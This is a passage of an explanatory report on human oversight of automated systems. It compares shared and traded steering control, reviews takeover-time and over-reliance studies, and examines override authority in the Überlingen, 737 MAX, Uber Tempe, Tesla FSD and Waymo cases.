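Here *θ* is the wheel's current angle, *θ<sub>d</sub>* and *θ<sub>m</sub>* are the targets of the driver and the machine, and *K<sub>d</sub>* and *K<sub>m</sub>* are their stiffnesses. The wheel settles where the two pulls cancel:

$$\theta = \frac{K_d\theta_d + K_m\theta_m}{K_d + K_m}$$

This is an average of the two targets, weighted by stiffness. Drivers become stiffer by gripping harder and tensing their arms, while designers set the stiffness of the automation.

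Suppose a deer is standing in the road. The driver tries to steer 10 degrees left and the automation 10 degrees right. If they hold the wheel equally stiffly, it stays at zero and the car hits the deer, although either one steering alone would have missed it. If the driver is three times as stiff, the wheel settles at 5 degrees left, which may not be enough.

Izadi and colleagues reproduced this stalemate in a computer simulation, then largely removed it by making the automation less stiff when its target opposed the driver's. But the simulation had no human drivers, and the software was given the driver's target and stiffness, which a real car would have to estimate. Reducing the automation's stiffness also favours a driver who is wrong. The model therefore includes a minimum torque for a safe manoeuvre, and the higher the researchers set it, the more strongly the driver and automation opposed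 each other.

Traded control avoids these fights because only one party steers at a time. The difficulty is getting from one to the other.

### Takeover times

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, defines takeover time as the time from the automation's request until the driver starts driving manually. This does not include the time the driver needs to drive well again. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which driving was still worse during the first 20 seconds after an automation failure.

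*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found shorter average times when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when drivers had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. Experiments that rehearse takeovers may therefore make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road. Times were longer when drivers were holding a device or looking at another task. Conditions with longer average times also had larger differences between drivers, so a time limit based on the average would be too short for many drivers in those conditions.

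Some cars give drivers far less time to take over than the average driver needs. In tests with real vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* found that one car requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. The paper cites an average reaction time of about 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in that time, but only 16 metres in 0.56 seconds.

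### What happened in the driving simulators

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared shared and traded control in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Twenty-four people from Delft University of Technology overtook slower traffic on a simulated rural road. They could steer but not brake. In every automated run, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. With shared control, the driver and the automation could both apply steering torque throughout. With traded control, the automation's steering switched off when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres (N·m) of torque, and it returned gradually once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

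Drivers reacted sooner with shared control than with traded control (by 1.33 standard deviations), pushed less hard at their peak, and had a slightly longer time to collision. The difference in reaction time may be partly an artefact. The researchers counted a reaction under traded control when the driver took over, but under shared control when the driver's and automation's torques started to conflict. A driver already holding the wheel firmly might therefore count as reacting as soon as the automation turned the other way. Time to collision does not have this problem, but it improved by only 0.35 standard deviations.

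The ratings would have been a poor guide to the drivers' behavior. Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when the torques conflicted less, but the software followed a prerecorded path and had no model of the driver. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method. They used simple versions of both modes, without the warnings that a commercial traded-control system would give.

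*Who's the Boss?* describes an earlier experiment in which 11 drivers tried three ways of dividing the steering with automation: sharing control, switching an autopilot on and off with a button, and steering manually while an "active safety" system took over when it predicted a collision. Each run had ten obstacles, two invisible to the driver and another two invisible to the automation. Drivers had about four seconds to avoid an obstacle once they could see it.

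The teams hit 1.8% of the obstacles with shared control, 3.0% with the autopilot and 6.7% with active safety, although the overall differences were not statistically significant. Most of the active-safety collisions involved obstacles the driver could not see. Perhaps drivers who saw an empty road resisted the system's swerve or steered back too soon.

### When there is only a second

The balance changes when drivers have less time. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) gave 48 drivers about one second to avoid pedestrians, deer and other vehicles. One group had a disconnected wheel, so only the automation steered during an emergency. The other two groups shared control, one with stiff automation and one with soft. Ignoring forces from the road, a driver would have needed about 10 N·m to hold the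 wheel 30 degrees away from the stiff automation's target, and about 3 N·m with the soft automation.

The automation worked in the first eight emergencies for each driver. In the final run it failed, either by not responding to an obstacle or by swerving into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Steering | Collisions when the automation worked | Collisions when it did nothing | Collisions when it swerved wrongly |
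|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected wheel | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Stiff shared control | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Soft shared control | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The differences were significant in the first and last columns but not in the middle one. A softer wheel let drivers correct a wrong swerve but also let them interfere with a correct one. Drivers in the stiff-wheel group said they had recognised the wrong swerve but found it hard to override in time.

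In the debate he published with colleagues, de Winter uses these results to argue for traded control. If the automation acts correctly in 990 of 1,000 emergencies and swerves wrongly in the other 10, he expects 10 collisions with the disconnected wheel, 55 with stiff shared control and 228 with soft shared control.

That calculation treats wrong swerves as a share of emergencies, but in the experiment they happened when there was no emergency. On the road, their number would depend on how far people drive. With the same collision rates, the soft wheel would do better than the disconnected one if there were more than about 360 wrong swerves for every 1,000 real emergencies. Real emergencies are rare in any one car, so even a low hourly rate of false alarms might reach that ratio. The estimate is very uncertain because only eight drivers per group experienced a wrong swerve, but it shows that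 an assessor needs to know the false-alarm rate before choosing between the designs.

### Routine driving and smoother handovers

Shared control improves ordinary lane-keeping only slightly. De Winter cites a simulator study in which drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 cm from the lane centre with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with shared steering, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could easily cancel out the benefit. Many studies, including this one, compare shared control with manual driving, but far fewer compare it directly with traded control.

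De Winter's co-author Abbink argues that the real benefit of shared control appears when automation fails. In a 2008 experiment, a simulated sensor failed just before a curve. All the drivers with traded control left the road, while those with shared control stayed in their lane. De Winter replies that a complete failure at such a bad moment is rare. Both can be right, since rare failures may still account for many of the deaths.

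Designers can also combine simultaneous and turn-taking interaction. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, let the driver and the automation share control during the handover. This improved safety overall among 32 drivers. But when another vehicle braked suddenly, the differences between drivers grew, mainly because some found the shared handover mentally demanding.

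*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary study comparing two ways of starting a handover in aviation. Participants flew simulated missions without help, with an autopilot they could switch on themselves, and with an AI that proposed taking over. Their average performance scores were 64%, 81% and 89% respectively, and reported workload fell slightly from each condition to the next. They missed 33.3%, 12.5% and 8.3% of their targets. These percentages could come from as few as 24 targets per condition, in which case participants would have missed only one more target with the autopilot than with the AI. The paper lists the sessions in the same order in both rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

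### Who judges first

When a machine only gives advice, there is no force to share, and the order of turns matters more. *Human-AI Collaboration Is Not Very Collaborative Yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) reviewed 105 papers on AI-assisted decisions and found that simple forms of interaction dominated. *AI as Collaborative Partner* (Gervasio, Sequeira et al., 2025) likewise describes much of the communication in current research as rigid and turn-based. Such turn-based experiments may therefore reveal little about a controller and an assistant that interrupt each other.

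There are three basic orders:

- **Machine first:** the person sees the advice before making a judgement. The tower assistant usually works this way when it changes the sequence.
- **Human first:** the person records an answer, sees the advice and then makes a final decision.
- **Both independently:** neither sees the other's answer until both are on record, and a rule or another person settles any disagreement.

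*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both are easier to measure in the human-first order, where participants answer before seeing the AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the usual set-up to earlier research on how people take advice from other people. In a typical example from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants make a prediction and rate their confidence, read the AI's prediction and explanation, then answer again.

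Suppose a controller judges 200 yes-or-no cases and the machine is wrong in 20 of them. The controller's first answer is right in 16 of those 20, but they switch to the machine's wrong answer in four of those 16, so the over-reliance rate is 25%. In the remaining four of the 20, the controller's first answer was also wrong, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree. In a machine-first test, the assessor would see only eight wrong final answers and could not tell how many were the controller's own mistakes.

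Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice and varied whether they gave a provisional answer before seeing it. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They also found the advice less useful, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not make them slower. Answering first made these radiologists more independent of the AI, but this does not show that they became better at recognising its mistakes.

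Another advantage of independent answers is that agreement between them is evidence that they are right. If a person and a machine are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 82% of cases and be right in almost 99% of those. Someone has to settle the remaining 18%. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, since cases that are difficult for one are often difficult for the other. If the person sees the machine's answer first, they may agree more often, but each agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

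### When the team beats its better member

Many studies compare the team with the person working alone, which is a low bar if the machine alone would do better than both. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, compares the team with whichever of the two does better alone. On average, the team did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something. Teams tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better.

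Later experiments suggest why decisions are difficult to improve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People who saw the AI's answers directly also adopted its wrong answers more often than not, even though independent human judgement would have been most useful on those questions.

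In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it introduced an error more than twice as often as they corrected one. Overriding it at random would introduce errors three times as often as it corrected them. Across the ways of presenting the advice that the experiment compared, where people followed correct advice 10 percentage points more often, they overrode wrong advice about 9 points less often. Because correct advice was three times as common, the team's accuracy would still rise by about 5 points. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would approve of the change, even though the operators had become worse at catching the AI's errors.

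In *Who's the Boss?*, drivers who shared control with automation hit 1.8% of the obstacles, whereas either party alone would have hit 20%. But the researchers had chosen the obstacles so that the driver, the automation or both could detect each one. The teams also hit a few obstacles that both parties could detect, although neither party hit any of those when driving alone. A second party helps when it notices what the first one misses, but it can otherwise make things worse. An assessor should find out whether a person's errors differ from a machine's before claiming that they make each other safer.

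### Matching the pattern to the time available

With about a second to act, there is no time for a handover, so the machine has to act by itself. The main design choice is how easily the driver can resist it. Automatic emergency braking suits this approach because it is fairly easy to establish that a crash is imminent and that braking is the right response.

Results from the driving experiments tend to favour shared control when drivers have only a few seconds to respond, since their hands are already on the wheel. Traded control is more attractive when the automation can predict its own limits and give a long warning. De Winter and colleagues mention a Mercedes-Benz system that gave drivers 10 seconds to take over, but only on certain stretches of motorway and at up to 60 km/h. They broadly agree that traded control suits simple surroundings and shared control more complex ones, though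 they present this as a hypothesis.

When a decision can wait for minutes, such as reading a scan, there is usually time for the human to judge first or independently of the AI. A tower controller in heavy traffic would hardly have time to write down a sequence before seeing each AI proposal, but could do so for a sample of cases in a simulator. This would let an assessor measure over-reliance without slowing real traffic.

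As with the MRI scanner, whether an interaction counts as concurrent or turn-taking depends on the timescale. In George and colleagues' traded mode, the wheel could change hands several times during a drive of about 100 seconds. The parties would appear to alternate in a log divided into fractions of a second, but to share the steering if the whole drive were logged as one interval. Likewise, if a person and a machine swap a task every five seconds, a log with ten-second intervals will show both at work in every interval.

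The timescale that matters for safety is how long a mistake remains correctable. If a driver's turn begins three seconds after the automation's mistake, the driver can still help when the danger is ten seconds away, but not when it is one second away. An assessor who answers the Partnership on AI's question 9 should therefore also record how long each party's turn lasts and how quickly a mistake becomes irreversible.

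## Accident investigations and unclear authority

Several well-documented accidents show the difference between a nominal override, which exists in the design or the manual, and a usable one. An override is usable only if the operator learns of the problem early enough to act and knows what to do.

### Überlingen: climb or descend?

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft by their transponders and works independently of controllers. At that height, if two aircraft are within about 35 seconds of a collision, their TCAS units issue coordinated advisories, one to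 climb and the other to descend. TCAS cannot control the aircraft, so the pilots have to carry out the advisory.

The German accident investigation bureau reconstructed the sequence in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alarm sounds at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, whose controllers then try eleven times to phone Zurich |
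| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb; the captain replies that the controller "is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, then gives the wrong position for the Boeing |
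| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent; the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Maintenance work had cut the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres and, without his knowledge, disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen.

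Either order would probably have prevented the collision if only one crew had descended. Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet before they met, so if either had stayed level, the other would have passed several hundred feet below it. TCAS could reverse its advisories, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. These two never met that condition because they stayed at nearly the same altitude as they descended.

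Only the pilots had action authority, but they had no clear rule about which order to override. They had enough time to act, since training guidance expected them to respond to an advisory within five seconds and they had 36.

The controller was in a worse position, because TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground. Under international rules, once an aircraft left its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre. Read literally, this rule meant that he stopped being responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart as soon as the Boeing began to descend. He then repeated his instruction to the Tupolev, unaware that anything had changed.

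### The rule on precedence

Before the accident, documents gave pilots different guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. Procedures for pilots from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, described TCAS as an aid and left captains "full authority" to choose how to resolve a traffic conflict. A technical annex warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS advisory. ICAO's 1997 training guidance was more explicit and advised pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. But the Tupolev's operations manual ranked looking out for traffic and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes of the accident.

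In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction. ICAO's revised procedure requires this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. It also forbids manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the advisory. A related amendment on airlines' training and procedures became applicable on 27 November 2003 (ICAO, 2003).

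The clearer rule has not produced reliable compliance. In *What's Going On Up There*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours in Europe and classified only 38% of advisories as "followed". Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* adds that in 34% of cases pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Many of the other failures were probably weak responses, since FlightGlobal reports that about half the pilots advised to climb or descend did not reach the required vertical speed.

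Learmount describes a near miss in which a Boeing 767 crew climbed on a controller's instruction although TCAS had advised them to descend, while an Airbus A319 climbed as TCAS advised. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. Airbus has developed a function that helps crews follow advisories through the autopilot or flight director. This could make responses more consistent, but it also gives automation a larger role in carrying out the advisories it issues.

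### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) identified one that was central to the question of authority: a single faulty sensor was feeding an automatic function, MCAS, that Boeing had not disclosed to pilots.

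MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when the sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. The Lion Air captain countered it more than twenty times over several minutes, then handed over to the first officer, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. They could have cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches, but they did not know MCAS existed and were trying to diagnose the problem with several warnings active at once.

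On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off power to the stabiliser motor with the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew had only a limited time to use the override before the forces on the tail became too strong, so knowing about it was not enough.

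Both crews formally had full decision authority, but MCAS automatically started and carried out stabiliser movements with no dedicated cockpit indication. This puts it near the top of Sheridan's scale.

MCAS was conventional software with fixed rules and no machine learning, so EASA's AI levels would not have covered it. The lesson about authority still applies to AI, because the crews' difficulty came from what MCAS could move, how often it could act and what they knew about it. A machine-learning system with the same authority would cause the same difficulty, and its behaviour might be harder to predict.

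Boeing announced that, with its software changes, MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots would always be able to overcome it with the control column. A pilot can now counter MCAS by pulling back, even before working out what is wrong. Boeing also updated the manuals and training.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take control if the system failed, which she could do with the steering wheel, the pedals or a button.

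The operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg, a pedestrian, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the board's finding as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The operator was looking down towards her phone.

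*Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the crash, reports that 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary obstacle. It then recognised a bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. Uber had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the car could only slow down gradually. The system alerted the operator about 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away.

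Uber thus relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the system did not alert the operator until it was too late. At 40 mph, the car was about 100 metres from Herzberg when the system first detected her. If it had raised an alert then, a driver with the average reaction time of 2.72 seconds cited earlier could have stopped in roughly 70 metres. But a system that raised an alarm for every object it could not classify would probably produce so many false alarms that operators would start to ignore them.

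The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no formal safety plan. Uber told investigators that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That would have prevented the crash but would not have addressed the operator's inattention.

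### Tesla cars under driver supervision

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver has to pay attention and intervene when necessary. The driver can override the system at any time, and the main US investigation is about whether drivers learn early enough that they need to.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in glare, fog or similar conditions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also showed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

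A driver in fog can see that visibility is poor, but not how much the cameras are missing. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked for the time between the last visibility alert and each crash, which an assessor would need to judge whether the driver had time to override the system.

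Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes an engineering analysis as the step that typically precedes a recall.

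A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations. According to Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, the investigation covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reported crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The drivers could have braked, but a driver whose car normally stops at red lights may realise only at the last moment that it will not.

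Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in 2023, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to keep drivers more attentive while using Autopilot, its simpler system. In a 2026 letter to the transportation secretary, described by the Turkish news site Haberler.com, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from that year. The videos don't show how common this is, but they suggest the recall did not end the problem.

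More deaths followed in the autumn of 2026. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports a crash in New Jersey that killed a man. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in federal records. In both cases, redactions limit what the public can learn.

In its visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. The driver may therefore have been steering at the moment of impact, for example after taking over ten seconds earlier. Taking over can also go wrong. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports a fatal crash in which the driver had overridden FSD.

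### What a form would have recorded

For each of these arrangements, an assessor could truthfully have answered yes to the question "Can the operator override the system?"

| Case | Override on paper | Time available | What the operator lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | The Tupolev's crew could disregard the controller or TCAS | 36 seconds after the advisories conflicted | A clear rule on which to follow |
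| Lion Air 610 | Trim switches and cut-out switches | Several minutes | Knowledge that MCAS existed |
| Ethiopian 302 | The same switches, then trimming by hand | Less than six minutes, and less at high speed | A way to move the stabiliser by hand |
| Tempe | Steering wheel, pedals or button | 5.6 seconds after detection; 0.2 after the alert | Attention, and an earlier alert |
| Tesla visibility crashes | Steering wheel and brake | Unpublished; some alerts came just before impact | A timely warning that the cameras were impaired |

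The answer to the Partnership on AI's question about goals would also have been yes. Its case study on autonomous vehicles, in which the AI leads and humans can intervene, accurately describes the Tempe car but does not indicate the danger.

In these cases, operators had too little time to understand the problem and respond, even when the emergency lasted several minutes. The Lion Air crew had minutes, but spent them trying to find out what was happening. An assessor should therefore measure the time available from when the operator can first know that they need to act, then subtract the time they need to understand the problem and respond. In Tempe, if measured from the alert, the result is negative for any human driver.

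After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars to submit safety self-assessments, as NHTSA (2020) acknowledged in its reply. These assessments would be more useful if companies reported these times in them, and not only whether an operator was present.

Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026, doesn't give its occupant even a nominal override. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a car without a conventional steering wheel or pedals, and opens an audit of how Tesla certified it. A form could correctly record that the occupant has no override.

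### Missing successes and missing mileage

Accidents are a biased sample because investigators seldom see successful overrides. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had similar trouble in the same aircraft, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. They left an incomplete entry in the defect log, and the airline did not fix the fault. If the aircraft had not crashed on its next flight, few people would have heard of their success. Drivers who brake in time when a fogged camera misses a hazard usually leave even less of a record.

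Estimating risk from the nine crashes also requires knowing the distance driven, and a fair comparison with manual driving would need similar roads and weather. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those totals alone would not separate miles driven in fog from miles driven in sunshine. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

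Investigators also know the outcome, so they can easily see that the object detected 5.6 seconds before impact was the one that mattered. The operator and the software had to pick it out from everything else on the road. The reports also do not necessarily settle who should be held responsible. The law governing the BFU's investigations makes prevention their sole objective and excludes assigning blame.

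Records of ordinary operation avoid some of this bias. EUROCONTROL's radar study included TCAS encounters that ended safely, so it could calculate a compliance rate. But EUROCONTROL said in FlightGlobal that the study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether incorrect responses made flying less safe.

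## How autonomy and oversight change after deployment

An assessment before launch covers one version of the software, one set of permitted conditions and operators who are new to the system. After deployment, developers update the software, and companies get permission to use it in more places. Operators come to rely on it more, and they may lose some of the skill they need to work without it.

Driverless taxis provide some of the best evidence on software updates and expanded operating conditions, because their operators have to report defects and ask permission to expand. Cars with a supervising driver, such as Tesla's, also receive updates, and a new version can change what the driver has to watch for.

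### Waymo on the freeway

In 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, added freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes what followed. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

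The software had either failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second would be a failure of goal alignment. A ranking of hazards that works on one kind of road can be wrong on another, so testing on city streets is weak evidence of how the software will behave on freeways.

The June update evidently left part of the problem unsolved. In November, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles after its cars entered closed freeway lanes eleven times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

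These numbers are small for a fleet that drives more than four million miles a week, but calculating a failure rate would require the fleet's freeway mileage. The June remedy also let remote staff do more when a car enters a construction zone, so a description of their role from May would have been out of date by July.

### What California counts as a change

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company needs fresh approval before it does any of the following:

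- adds or changes a level of automation, a type of road, a geographic area or a vehicle model
- changes the days or hours of operation
- removes a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph

The company also has to submit an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. For most vehicles other than heavy trucks, it must also drive at least 25,000 test miles, a distance Waymo's fleet covers in about an hour. If nothing goes wrong in 25,000 miles, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in about 8,300 miles. The test miles can therefore expose only frequent problems, so most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

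The list does not require DMV approval for a software update alone, even one that introduces a new behaviour. The DMV does learn of an update that repairs a known safety defect, because the company must send it the defect report on the day it files the report with NHTSA. The speed threshold also allows a company to raise the limit from 50 to 65 mph on the same type of road without fresh approval, although braking distance would grow by about 70%.

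The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service, has its own requirement. Waymo sent it an updated passenger safety plan in January 2026, after the DMV approved a new vehicle and more territory, including San Diego and Sacramento. The commission also asked whether companies should submit a new attestation each time they expand their operating conditions in ways that affect the plan. Waymo (2026) objected that the attestation is meant to give new companies experience on the road, which an established company already has.

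That is a fair argument for extending a service to a similar neighbourhood, but a weaker one for extending it to a new type of road. By February 2026 Waymo was reporting 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles, but its cars still drove into freeway construction zones that spring.

### What remote staff decide

A passenger may have no controls, but people elsewhere help the car when its software requests it. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these people do. Their replies describe quite different powers:

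| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they move the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres, or approve ones the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions, from whether a cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle | Only from a traffic lane to the shoulder, at 2 mph; never used outside training |
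| Tesla | Give advice or change the car's path | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says that Aurora's trucks act on advice only when they can do so safely. The other companies gave similar assurances. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Nominally, the software had the final decision and could have rejected the advice. This reverses the usual override problem, because the software was supposed to catch the person's mistake.

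None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen and that its software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers, so it considers the raw number immaterial to the software's performance. Requests the software resolves itself do differ from those that leave the car waiting, but Waymo could publish the two counts separately.

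Staffing figures are a poor substitute for data on how often vehicles request help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles each. If every request took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could handle one request for every three miles the fleet drives, but the same staffing would also be consistent with agents who are idle most of the time. The figures also go out of date quickly. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, which would be 64 per agent if staffing had not changed. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, the most Waymo had recorded there in a month.

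### When every car needs help at once

A shared pool of human assistants works well when cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant and wait for the answer. By about 5 pm, the cars were sending far more requests than usual and answers were slow. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

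Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. After more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the cars eventually drove on by themselves. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

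If all 829 cars requested help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about six minutes to clear the queue, and each car might need help again at the next junction. Markey's office was more concerned about transmission delays, which averaged between 100 and about 300 milliseconds one way. Those delays matter if a remote person is steering, but the wait for a free agent mattered far more in the blackout.

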